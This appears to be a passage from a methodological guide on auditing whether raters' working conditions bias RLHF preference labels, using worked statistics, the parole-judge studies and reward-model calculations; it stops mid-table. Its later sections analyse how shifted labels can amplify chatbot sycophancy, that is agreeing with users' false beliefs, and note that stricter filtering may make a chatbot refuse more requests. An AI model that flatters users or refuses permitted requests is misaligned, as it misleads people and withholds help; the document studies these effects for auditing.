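Most regressions drop labels that have a missing value, without warning. Zilinskas and colleagues started with 137,293 votes and had all the measurements for 127,092. Their measure of vocabulary variety requires at least 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it excluded pairs with a very short answer. In the formatting-only model, the estimate for bold text rose from 19.0% on nearly all the votes to 20.4% on the complete ones. It fell to 11.0% when they added the extra features. Because they used the complete votes for both of the last two estimates, they could separate the effect of losing votes from the effect of changing the model.

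Labels that can't be linked to work records may come disproportionately from the worst conditions. Suppose a change of rater IDs leaves another 1,000 labels unlinked, and all of them come from a crisis-support batch, so exposure was certainly high. If raters chose the validating response in none of them, it would have 2,320 of the 5,000 high-exposure labels, or 46.4%. If they chose it in all of them, its share would be 66.4%. The high-exposure share could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 points below the low-exposure share to 14.4 points above it.

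That range includes absurd cases. If the win rate in the missing labels were between 45% and 65%, the gap would be between 3.4 and 7.4 points. In this example the developer still has the choices, so the third party can calculate the actual share even without rater codes. It needs to assume a range for the win rate when the labels themselves are gone, for example because the vendor discarded them in quality checks.

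Missing exposure values should never be replaced with zeros. Spreadsheets and scripts often make this substitution, which would place raters with no records among the least exposed. The auditor should count missing values by vendor, month and condition before fitting any model. If late-night labels are missing three times as often as daytime ones, the estimate for night work rests on an unrepresentative sample of that work.

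### Testing several outcomes

Testing many outcomes or trying many exposure formulas raises the chance of a false positive. The auditor should name one combination of outcome and exposure formula as the main test, such as the validating share against prior exposure, and correct the other tests for multiple comparisons.

Suppose an auditor tests five outcomes against exposure. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if exposure had no effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05/5:

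| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won by the validating response | 0.004 | 0.01 | Passes |
| Ties | 0.018 | 0.02 | Passes |
| Won by the longer response | 0.028 | 0.03 | Passes |
| Won by the first response | 0.21 | 0.04 | Fails |
| Won by the refusing response | 0.64 | 0.05 | Fails |

Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the lowest result in the table that meets its threshold and everything above it, which gives three findings. The stricter Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01 for every p-value, and only the validating share passes. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false finding, whereas Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected proportion of false findings among those accepted. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for problems worth investigating, but a finding that could end a vendor's contract should also pass Bonferroni.

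Neither method corrects standard errors that ignore the design effect. If the p-values are calculated as if all 12,000 labels were independent, most will be too small before either method is applied.

Another difficulty is that even trivial effects can be statistically significant in very large datasets. Zilinskas and colleagues used 137,113 votes to test whether formatting features worked in combination, for instance whether bold text mattered more under headers. None of the ten combinations was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A joint test of all ten was highly significant, yet adding them did not improve the model's accuracy. An auditor should therefore state in advance how large an effect would matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do this for the main comparison in their pilot study of chatbots, requiring a difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations as well as a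 significant result after a Bonferroni correction.

### How many raters an audit needs

Eckman and colleagues contrast surveys, where researchers set the sample size beforehand, with active learning, where developers collect labels until accuracy stops improving. An audit should also set its sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding labels until a difference becomes significant will eventually find one by chance.

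For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the 5% level, the standard error must be no more than the gap divided by 2.8. The invented audit, with its standard error of 2.14 points, just meets this condition for a gap of six points. Detecting a gap of three points takes far more people, even with equal numbers at high and low exposure and the same ρ of 0.02:

| Labels per rater | Design effect | Raters needed | Total labels |
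|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 346 | 17,300 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 260 | 26,000 |
| 200 | 4.98 | 218 | 43,600 |
| 400 | 8.98 | 196 | 78,400 |

Going from 200 to 400 labels per rater reduces the number of raters needed by only 22 and adds nearly 35,000 labels in total. With fewer than about 174 raters, no number of labels would be enough. An auditor who tests five outcomes with the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 needs about 50% more raters.

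Following the same people under both conditions requires far fewer raters. If each rater judges 100 pairs at low exposure and 100 at high exposure, her general liking for validation affects both halves equally and drops out of the difference. About 43 raters would then be enough to detect a gap of three points if exposure affected everyone alike. If its effect varied between people with a standard deviation of five points, the audit would need about 65. This design suits conditions that change from day to day, such as hours into a shift. It works less well for strain that lasts for weeks, because raters would carry it into their low-exposure days.

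These figures count only informative pairs, in which one response is clearly more validating than the other. If a quarter of pairs are informative, each rater must compare 800 pairs to produce 200 useful labels, which takes more than 13 hours at one minute per pair. The auditor can save time by first measuring how validating each response is, then sending raters more of the pairs that differ.

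## Separating the effect of conditions from other causes

The six-point gap in the invented audit of 60 raters turned out to be a difference between two vendors. Many other things can change at the same time as raters' exposure. Suppose a developer starts a crisis-support project, and the more validating response begins to win more often. Raters are reading more distressing prompts, but those prompts may also warrant more sympathy, whoever judges the answers. The developer has also switched to a newer model that writes better condolences. The rubric now includes acknowledging the user's feelings, and half the raters are new to the project. Any of these changes could make validating responses win more often without altering any rater's state.

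Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' taste for validation rises with cumulative exposure. They accept that such a rise would show only an association unless the study's design separated exposure from changes in the tasks and other conditions.

### Parole judges and the order of cases

The most famous claim that tiredness changes professional judgments faced the problem of separating tiredness from other causes. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges on 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the share returned to about 65% after a meal. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire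 judges until they default to the easier option of denying the request.

The researchers addressed other explanations for the decline. Judges chose when to eat, but they could not plan breaks around the coming cases because they learned a case's details only when the prisoner appeared. The order of cases depended mostly on when lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. The decline persisted after controls for the judge, the severity of the crime, earlier imprisonments, time served and rehabilitation plans. But the researchers did not measure mood or mental fatigue, and they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference.

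Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, replied that the conclusion depends on case order being unrelated to meal times. They collected 227 decisions from 12 more hearing days and interviewed hearing participants, including three lawyers and a judge. They concluded that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. According to Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after controlling for legal representation, but did not report whether it shrank.

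Glöckner thought the effect was suspiciously large. The fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% is an odds ratio of 35, or nearly two standard deviations, while the 23-laboratory test of depleted self-control found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. He showed by simulation that a judge who never tires could produce much of the decline. In the original data, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. The simulated judge grants 36% of requests, always correctly, and postpones any case that would run past the end of a one-hour session. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12% of the favourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that fit would be favourable. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings there.

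The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take. If she can't, the decline disappears. A decline of about 15 points returns if the analyst drops the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues did for their graph, and also makes each ruling slightly resemble the one before it. Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, but he admits that it does not explain why judges were so lenient first thing in the morning.

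Two of the original researchers have since collected new data from the same parole setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found that in 804 rulings the share granted fell from 60% to around 30%. With controls, each later position in a session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Unlike the first study, this one kept the late cases, and its tests found little sign that planning for session length was the main reason for the decline. It also left out postponed decisions, which the first study had counted as rejections. Postponements became more common later in a session, so leaving them out may have made the decline look smaller. An order effect probably exists in these hearings, but at no more than about half the size first reported, and nobody has shown that tiredness causes it.

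Raters could produce the same artefact by choosing which comparisons to do. A rater with five minutes left in her shift may skip a pair of long, emotional answers and take a short, factual pair instead, so her last labels would come from a different kind of comparison. An auditor should keep those labels and use the records of unfinished tasks to check whether long items become rarer towards the end of a shift.

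### Whether to adjust for vendor

A confounder influences both the working condition and the labels, such as a vendor's choice of where to recruit, and controlling for it removes a false effect. Controlling for a mediator, which is a step through which the condition affects the labels, removes part of the true effect. Vendor can be both a confounder and a mediator, because a vendor decides whom to hire and how long they work.

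| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift length | Six hours | Ten hours |
| Share won by the validating response | 52% | 60% |
| Share if everyone worked six hours (unknown to the auditor) | 52% | 57% |

In this invented case, long shifts account for three of the eight extra points at Vendor B, and recruitment accounts for the other five. A simple comparison of the vendors would attribute all eight to the shifts. A regression that estimates a separate weight on validation for each vendor cannot isolate the effect of shifts, because everyone at a vendor works the same hours. No choice of controls will recover the three points from these data. The auditor needs labels from before Vendor B introduced the ten-hour shift, or from a site where it runs both schedules.

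When hours vary within vendors, the variables to adjust for depend on the question. The auditor should adjust for vendor to find out whether a rater judges differently on her longer days. If the question is what would happen if Vendor B adopted Vendor A's schedule, the auditor should adjust for traits raters had before joining the vendor, such as first language and earlier training, but not for the vendor's own policies. If long hours make raters read faster, and faster reading changes their choices, adjusting for time per comparison hides some of the effect of long hours.

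### Random routing of items and breaks

Most of these difficulties disappear if software randomly assigns each rater's comparisons and break times. Randomising the order of items makes sad or difficult pairs equally likely in every hour. It does not randomise tiredness, because every rater works the hours in the same order, and those who go home ill miss the later ones. To vary tiredness at random, the auditor can randomise when raters take breaks. For example, each day a random half of the raters could get a 20-minute break after three hours and the rest after five. During hours four and five, one group has rested and the other has not, although both get the same amount of rest by the end of the shift.

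Some raters will ignore the schedule. If 80% of the early group and 20% of the other group take an early break, the auditor should still compare the groups as the lottery formed them. A difference of 1.8 points between the groups would imply an effect of 1.8 / (0.8 − 0.2) = 3 points per early break, provided the schedule affected choices only through the breaks. Comparing raters who took an early break with those who didn't could mix the effect of the break with that of exhaustion, because the most exhausted raters may be the most likely to stop.

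Sometimes a company already assigns work almost at random. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* studied credit decisions at a bank where an electronic system queued loan applications and, according to the bank, officers could not control the order. The researchers checked whether repayment rates varied with the time of day, which would have suggested that riskier applications arrived at certain hours. But repayment can also depend on how well the officer judged the application, so an auditor of preference data should instead check features that are fixed before the rater sees the task, such as the prompt's topic, the length of the responses and the models that wrote them.

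Meier and colleagues ran 12 such checks on the parole cases, and only the presence of a lawyer varied with case order. One imbalance among 12 could easily be due to chance, but critics had pointed out this one 14 years earlier, so the researchers were right to take it seriously. They repeated the analysis, allowing separately for prisoners with and without lawyers, and the decline remained.

They also shuffled the case positions at random 500 times and found that the real order predicted rulings far better than the shuffled ones. An auditor can do the same with each rater's labels. Shuffling guards against chance patterns, but it can't detect confounding. If weak cases really did come last, the real order would predict rulings better than the shuffled ones even if working conditions had no effect.

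Random routing fails if raters can undo it by skipping items or swapping tasks. It can also fail when raters influence each other. Those who eat lunch together may all take the early break, regardless of which break the software assigns them, and may discuss difficult comparisons. The auditor could then randomise whole teams, but this would leave far fewer independent units.

### Anchor items in counterbalanced order

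Anchor items need no control over the rest of the work. Suppose raters judge a set of pairs in the first hour of a shift and again in the eighth, which gives 1,000 repeated judgments. In 800 of them the choice stays the same. In 120 the rater switches towards the validating response, and in 80 she switches away from it. The validating share has risen by (120 − 80) / 1,000, or four points. If the switches are independent and lateness makes no difference, the 200 switches should split about evenly, so

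z = (120 − 80) / √(120 + 80) = 40 / 14.1 ≈ 2.8

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time if the changes were independent, which is a strong assumption. If 50 raters each judged 20 anchors, and changes by the same rater had a correlation of only 0.06, the design effect would be 2.14 and z would fall to 1.9, just below the usual threshold.

Even a z of 2.8 does not show that lateness caused the change, because every late judgment was also a second viewing. A rater who remembers the advice in one response may skim it the second time and pay more attention to the sympathy in the other. That could produce the same 120 and 80 at any hour of the day. The auditor can separate the two explanations by having half the judgments made late first and early second:

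| Cause of the change | 500 judged early first | 500 judged late first | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 60 towards, 40 away | 60 towards, 40 away | +4 points |
| Second viewing | 60 towards, 40 away | 40 towards, 60 away | 0 |

Here "towards" means that the late choice was validating and the early one was not. Both groups shift in the same direction if lateness is the cause, but their shifts cancel out if the second viewing is the cause.

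An annotator can judge an anchor late in a shift before judging it early in one only if the two judgments fall on different days. Repeating each anchor a week later, at the other end of the shift, keeps the time between judgments similar for both orders. If the two points in the shift are seven hours apart, the gap is 175 hours for the early-first group and 161 hours for the late-first group. The rubric must also stay the same for both weeks, and the software should reverse the responses' positions equally often in each group.

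Raters' memory of their earlier answers can hide a real effect as well as create an apparent one. If raters recognise 30% of the pairs and repeat their first answer, a true change of four points appears as only 2.8. Rewording the anchors would make them harder to recognise, but Ghafouri and colleagues list sensitivity to wording as a separate reason that judgments change, so the auditor would have to randomise which wording came first.

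Counterbalancing assumes that a second viewing has the same effect in both groups. It might not, for instance if choices made at the end of a shift are easier to forget. One check is to compare only first viewings, 500 early and 500 late. Memory of the pair cannot affect these, but the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the repeated judgments, so this check will detect only large problems.

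Anchors detect only changes in judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. A rater who always takes it to mean supportive will never change her answer on an anchor, whatever the developer intended. If she starts the day reading it as informative and ends the day reading it as supportive, her answer will change, but a clearer rubric might help her more than a shorter shift.

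### The same rater under different conditions

Most existing datasets contain no anchors, but many raters work under varying conditions. An auditor can compare a rater's choices in her crisis-support weeks with her choices in ordinary weeks, even though the pairs are different. This removes the effect of her lasting tastes, but it assumes that nothing else that affects her choices differs between the two kinds of week.

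The parole study's regression controlled for each judge's general leniency, and all eight judges were more lenient at the start of a session than at the end. Neither fact resolves the criticisms about lawyers and session length, because those concern the cases rather than the judges.

An audit can test whether raters' exposure next week predicts their choices this week. Later exposure can't cause earlier choices, so if it predicts them, something else is probably changing along with exposure. For example, a vendor might send raters on a course before they start crisis work, and the course might teach them to value sympathy.

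The effect of cumulative exposure to distressing material is particularly hard to isolate because exposure rises with experience. A rater who prefers answers that validate the user after six months may have been worn down by the material, or may have learned what reviewers approve of. Comparing raters who have worked the same number of weeks but seen different amounts of distressing material would help if managers did not assign that material based on temperament.

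### Changes that reach vendors at different times

When a condition changes for some raters and not for others, the second group indicates what would have happened anyway. In the sample change log, 60 raters in Nairobi moved from hourly pay to pay per comparison on 11 March, while Vendor 1's other 60 raters did not. Suppose the validating share then changed as follows:

| Raters | Before 11 March | 11 to 29 March | Change |
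|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, now paid per comparison | 54% | 59% | +5 points |
| Vendor 1's other raters, still paid hourly | 53% | 56% | +3 points |

Both groups received the new rubric in early March, which may explain the three-point change they share. The remaining two points are the estimated effect of the pay change. The comparison stops on 29 March because Vendor 1 began suspending raters the next day.

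Difference-in-differences assumes that raters whose conditions changed and raters whose conditions didn't would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An auditor can check this assumption with an event study, which calculates the gap between the two groups for every week before and after the change. If the gap was steady for two months and then jumped, that is good evidence that the change had an effect. If the gap had been growing by half a point a week since January, a two-point increase may only continue that trend. The auditor should also ask why the vendor acted when it did. If it introduced piece rates because its raters were already getting careless, the piece rates will look responsible for the carelessness.

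The test is more convincing when several vendors change at different times, because an unrelated event is unlikely to coincide with every change. The right comparison is with vendors that have not yet changed, because the effect may still be growing at those that have. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed this problem in a 2021 paper on this kind of data. Suppose a new schedule raises the validating share by one point in the first week and by one more each week after, and Vendor 2 adopts it eight weeks after Vendor 1. Vendor 2's average rises by 2.5 points between the four weeks before its change and the four weeks after. Vendor 1's average rises by four points over the same period because the effect there is still growing. Using Vendor 1 as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 points, which has the wrong sign.

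Having few vendors also limits what this design can establish. If one of eight vendors changed its policy, the auditor can compare the jump at that vendor with the jumps found by treating each of the other seven as if it had changed. Even if the vendor that changed shows the largest jump, this would happen by chance one time in eight if the policy had no effect.

### Change points in a time series

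If the whole workforce changes at once, or the data have no rater IDs or vendor names, the auditor has only a series of daily or weekly shares. The auditor can use change-point analysis to look for dates when the series moves to a new level. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing these dates with operational events, including rubric updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy.

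A rubric update is supposed to change the labels, and a new model changes the texts that raters compare, so a jump in the series on either date is poor evidence that the raters' state changed. A jump when shifts lengthen, with the same rubric and models, is better evidence. The auditor still has to assume that nothing else happened that week and that the series would otherwise have stayed level.

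A jump can also match an event by chance. Suppose the log lists five well-spaced events in 26 weeks, and the auditor accepts any jump within a week of an event. Fifteen of the 26 weeks count as a match, so a jump at a random time would match 58% of the time. An analyst who hasn't seen the log should therefore find the change points first, and the auditor should decide how close a match must be before opening the log. The auditor can also check whether the jump appears only in labels from the workers affected by the event. If longer night shifts are responsible, labels from the day shift should not jump on the same date.

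### Findings that would count against the hypothesis

Suppose raters preferred the validating response in 52% of comparisons in March and 58% in June. Grief prompts rose from 20% of comparisons to 50% over the same period. In both months, raters chose the validating response 68% of the time on grief prompts and 48% of the time on the rest. The overall shares follow from the mix of topics: 0.2 × 68 + 0.8 × 48 = 52, and 0.5 × 68 + 0.5 × 48 = 58. Controlling for topic removes the entire six-point increase, so none of it needs to be attributed to the raters' state.

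Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk name this kind of result, along with some others, as evidence for or against their hypothesis. Each needs a caution.

| Finding | Hypothesis becomes | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labels stay stable over time after controls for topic, model version and rubric | Weaker | Raters under constant strain from the first week would also give stable labels |
| Drift disappears after those controls | Weaker | Controls can't separate a new rubric from a new schedule that began on the same day |
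| No drift within sessions, in data with rater IDs | Weaker | Strain from earlier safety labelling could affect a whole session equally |
| Drift remains after the controls and follows exposure | Stronger | Something unrecorded may also follow exposure |

The first caution matters most for a project whose working conditions never varied. An auditor would find no drift in the labels, no matter how biased they were, and would have to compare them with labels from rested raters who judged the same pairs.

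A null result also has to be precise. If three points is the smallest effect that matters, an interval from −1 to +2 counts against an effect that large, while one from −5 to +6 provides almost no evidence either way. Comparing topics can also help identify the cause. If raters' preference for warm answers grows as much on questions about tax forms as on questions about bereavement, distress is a less likely cause than ordinary tiredness or learning from reviewers.

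### Experiments that put raters at risk

The cleanest test of the distress hypothesis would randomly assign half the raters to weeks of prompts about abuse and suicide, and the other half to prompts about recipes. This could harm the first group, and raters who need the income can't easily refuse. American rules on human research mainly cover federally funded work, so a private developer may have no legal duty to submit such a plan to an ethics board. In a 2012 experiment, Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week, relying on its general terms of use for consent. The journal that published the results in 2014 later issued an expression of concern about the lack of specific consent.

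Assigning distressing prompts by lottery could be fairer than letting a manager choose who reads them, since somebody will read them anyway. This holds only if the lottery adds no exposure in total and every rater can decline without losing pay. Under those terms, it seems defensible to randomise the order in which volunteers do their normal work, but not to create extra distressing work for the audit.

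A safer experiment compares usual conditions with better ones. The auditor can randomly assign extra paid rest or a lower daily limit on distressing prompts, or randomise the week in which a new limit starts for each team. With staggered starts, every team eventually gets the improvement, and the teams still waiting serve as the comparison group.

The work removed from one group must not go to the other. If 60 raters go from 30 distressing prompts a day to 10, 1,200 prompts a day are left over. Giving them to the 60 raters in the other group would raise those raters' load from 30 to 50, which would harm them and exaggerate the difference between the groups. The developer should delay the leftover prompts or do without their labels.

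Even an intervention meant to help raters needs monitoring. In one experiment, moderators reported more stress after looking at cute pictures during their breaks. An outside body should review the plan, track raters' distress and have the power to stop the study. Managers should not know who withdrew.

Testing the effect of reducing exposure is slightly different from testing the effect of increasing it. If strain takes months to fade, two weeks of lighter work may leave raters' choices unchanged even though the original exposure had altered them. A longer trial would help, as would including newly hired raters, some of whom would start under the lower limit and never build up the strain.

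## Estimating the effect on the trained model and choosing a remedy

Whether strained raters matter to the trained model depends on the share of labels they supply, not on the size of the dataset. A developer may accept that these raters judged some comparisons differently but doubt that a few tired people could influence a dataset of a million labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this the natural objection to their hypothesis.

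### Why more labels do not remove a shared shift

Suppose rested raters prefer response y to response y′ with probability p, and strained raters prefer it with probability p + d. If strained raters supply a fraction f of the labels, the average preference is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p + d) = p + f × d

The size of the shift does not depend on the number of labels. With f = 0.20 and d = 0.15, a preference of 0.50 becomes 0.53 whether there are 10,000 labels or a million. As in the example of the grieving user, a larger dataset reduces only the random error, here from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.05 if the labels are independent. Averaging removes deviations only if they are independent and centre on zero, as when strained raters are equally likely to lean 15 points towards the validating response or 15 points away from it.

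The objection is right when the strained group stays small while the dataset grows. A thousand shifted labels in a million would move the average by only 0.015 points. Even then, the auditor should calculate f separately for each topic. Suppose crisis prompts make up 2% of a dataset, and one small team labels them all, producing 80% of those labels under strain. Labels made under strain are only 1.6% of the dataset, but they move the average preference on crisis prompts by 0.8 × 15 = 12 points.

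### From the labels to the chatbot's answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference that fits a preference p is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 when p = 0.50 and log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12 when p = 0.53, so the shifted labels give response y about 0.12 in extra reward.

How much this changes the chatbot depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for straying from its starting point. At the ideal optimum, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the chatbot writing y instead of y′ by exp(0.12 / λ):

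| Labels from strained raters | Average preference | Extra reward | Odds multiplied by, if λ = 1 | Odds multiplied by, if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, shifted by 10 points | 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 20%, shifted by 15 points | 0.53 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 3.3 |
| 80%, shifted by 15 points | 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 134 |

If the chatbot would otherwise write the two responses equally often, it writes y 53% of the time at odds of 1.13 and 77% of the time at odds of 3.3. With a weak penalty, a three-point bias in the labels could therefore become a 27-point bias in the answers.

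The figure of 134 is only illustrative, because the values of f and d are invented. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the preference exactly and that training reaches the ideal optimum. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so it may smooth the shift away or spread it to other topics. Some developers rescale rewards before training, so a penalty of 0.1 can have different effects in different projects.

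The formula also compares only two responses, but a chatbot can write countless others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives what happens across all of them. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any behaviour. When the penalty is strong, a behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it earn a higher average reward than those that don't. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the averages and even reverse whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

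The size of the change depends on how often the chatbot validated users before. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 would raise the share of answers that validate users from 50% to 77%, but from 2% to only about 6%.

Win rates can also mislead an auditor about the direction of the effect. Suppose the validating response has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 2% chance in the tenth, perhaps because it encourages something dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −3.89 for the tenth, so their average is slightly negative, and the reward model would score validating responses lower on average. The auditor should therefore convert preferences to log-odds before averaging them.

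Shapira and colleagues tested part of this chain. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The team then had a chatbot write N answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and decreased on the others. This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but the team did not trace the rewards back to particular raters or their working conditions.

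Later training is a better reason than dataset size to expect the shift to be diluted. Developers often train in several rounds with different raters, add rewards for checkable answers, or combine several reward models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that any of these could weaken or override the shift, and they leave open whether it persists. A developer that kept a copy of the model from each stage can measure how much of the shift remains.

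### A retraining test

The developer can replace many of these assumptions with an experiment on its own data. Suppose it has 60,000 labels on pairs in which one response is more validating, and raters made 24,000 of them under better conditions, such as short shifts with little prior exposure. In those labels the validating response wins 52% of the time, compared with 58% in the rest. The developer trains three reward models:

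| Training labels | Number | Won by the validating response |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60,000 | 55.6% |
| Better conditions only | 24,000 | 52% |
| Random subset | 24,000 | 55.6% |

The random subset is needed because a reward model trained on fewer labels usually performs worse. Comparing the two smaller models shows whether the choice of labels matters, and comparing the random-subset model with the full one shows the effect of having fewer labels. The random subset should have the same mix of topics, rubric versions and response lengths as the better-conditions labels. Otherwise, the smaller models may differ for other reasons, such as one being trained on fewer prompts about grief.

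About 60% of the random subset comes from worse conditions, so the contrast is only 3.6 points. Training a fourth model on 24,000 labels from the worse conditions would widen the contrast to six points. The developer should also train each model several times with different random seeds and draw several random subsets to find out how much the results vary by chance.

#### Why held-out labels can hide the problem

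Developers normally check a reward model against labels kept out of training. If those labels come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same shift. In this example, a model that predicts 55.6% would look better calibrated than one that predicts 52%, even if 52% is what rested raters would choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call this a blind spot in current evaluations.

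The test items therefore need fresh judgments from rested raters using the same rubric. Ideally, the raters are some of the original ones after time off, because new people might choose differently for reasons unrelated to rest. An 80% chance of distinguishing 52% from 55.6% at the 5% significance level requires about 1,500 independent judgments, and more if each rater judges many pairs.

Accuracy is too coarse for this comparison because it only counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Two reward models that both favor the validating response in every pair have identical accuracy, even if one predicts a 52% preference for it and the other 58%. The auditor should compare the predicted probabilities and the average score difference between validating and less validating responses.

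The developer can use best-of-N to estimate the effect on answers without training three chatbots. It generates 16 answers to each test prompt, scores the same 16 with each reward model, and counts how often each model's highest-scoring answer is validating. Full training may have a larger effect, so the result is a first estimate.

If the better-conditions model matches the rested raters more closely than the random-subset model does, that is a good reason to prefer labels collected under better conditions for training. It would not show that the conditions caused the difference, since the people on short shifts may also have had better instruction. If the full model does better on most topics and worse only on crisis prompts, discarding all the labels from long shifts would be wasteful, and the developer should concentrate on the crisis prompts.

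Rested raters can also be wrong. Someone who has spent weeks reading about bereavement may understand a grieving user better than a colleague just back from holiday. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences, and in what state, should define the training target, and a developer cannot answer that by comparing reward models. For answers to people in distress, the developer could also ask grief counsellors, or follow up with users to find out what helped them.

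### Filtering inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effects of removing some raters' judgments, but they did not select raters by working conditions. The two datasets they used, PRISM and PluriHarms, contain ratings instead of pairwise choices.

Researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave clearly different scores to identical replies from the same model. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the content gave the person no basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like confusion or inattention, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The classification relied on the researchers' judgment about what people could plausibly care about. It covered only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are.

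In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found seven. They judged the two requests to be equivalent in three of these pairs, and for those three, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

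To give each rater an overall measure, they sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The researchers' interpretation of a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences is questionable. Suppose one rater gives every self-harm prompt 80 and every privacy prompt 20, so her ratio is 0. Another gives 20 to the mild prompts in each theme and 80 to the severe ones, so his ratio is about 1. He may well be the better judge, especially since Li and colleagues chose prompts of widely varying severity.

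The headline figures from Ghafouri and colleagues, 18.6% of verdicts flipped and a shift of 13.2 points, come from the main text of their paper. Their appendix supports smaller effects:

| Result in the appendix | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 13.19 points | The gap in mean harm rating between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half |
| 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) | Verdicts that flipped when panels included only the more consistent half |
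| 11 of 150 prompts (7.3%) | Verdicts that flipped when panels included only the less consistent half |

If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the mean by half the gap, or about 6.6 points. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two sets of flips (28 of 150), but a developer would remove only one group. All the flips come from PluriHarms, in simulations that repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

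An 11.3% change in verdicts would still matter to a developer, but it probably overstates the effect of filtering ordinary data, because PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, where a small change in the panel can flip the verdict. Removing 50 raters at random might also flip some verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how many. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model and say it remains open whether filtering would improve one.

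### Noise or minority views

Filtering helps if the removed judgments are noise but does harm if they are a minority's considered views. The less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, so removing them made the remaining panel stricter. A chatbot trained on that panel's labels might refuse more requests.

Part of the disagreement appears to be real. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. But models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' judgments significantly better, which would be unlikely if the differences between people were pure noise.

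Traits barely predicted inconsistency in the analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues, so filtering on the ratio would probably not remove one demographic group. It could still remove people who share an opinion, such as those who consider most medical questions about self-harm acceptable.

A developer can learn more by asking the flagged raters to judge some comparisons again. A rater who repeats an unpopular choice probably means it, while one whose answers change at random is adding noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest scattering 15 to 20 repeated items through each rater's normal work, which in their example adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, though, a rater who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95%, so the results are precise enough for assessing a group but too imprecise to justify dismissing an individual.

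To reveal the effects of strain, repeated labels need to come from different working conditions. A rater who is exhausted for two months may make the same choice every time during those months, so a consistency filter would keep her labels. Filtering on agreement with colleagues also fails if everyone else on the team is exhausted, because it would remove the one rested rater.

### Comparing the remedies

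Suppose strained raters supplied 20,000 of a project's 100,000 labels, each 15 points too high, and the auditor has correctly identified those labels. Before any correction, the project's average is three points too high.

| Remedy | Shift that remains | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel with rested raters | None | $20,000 to $200,000, at $1 to $10 a label | New raters read the same distressing material |
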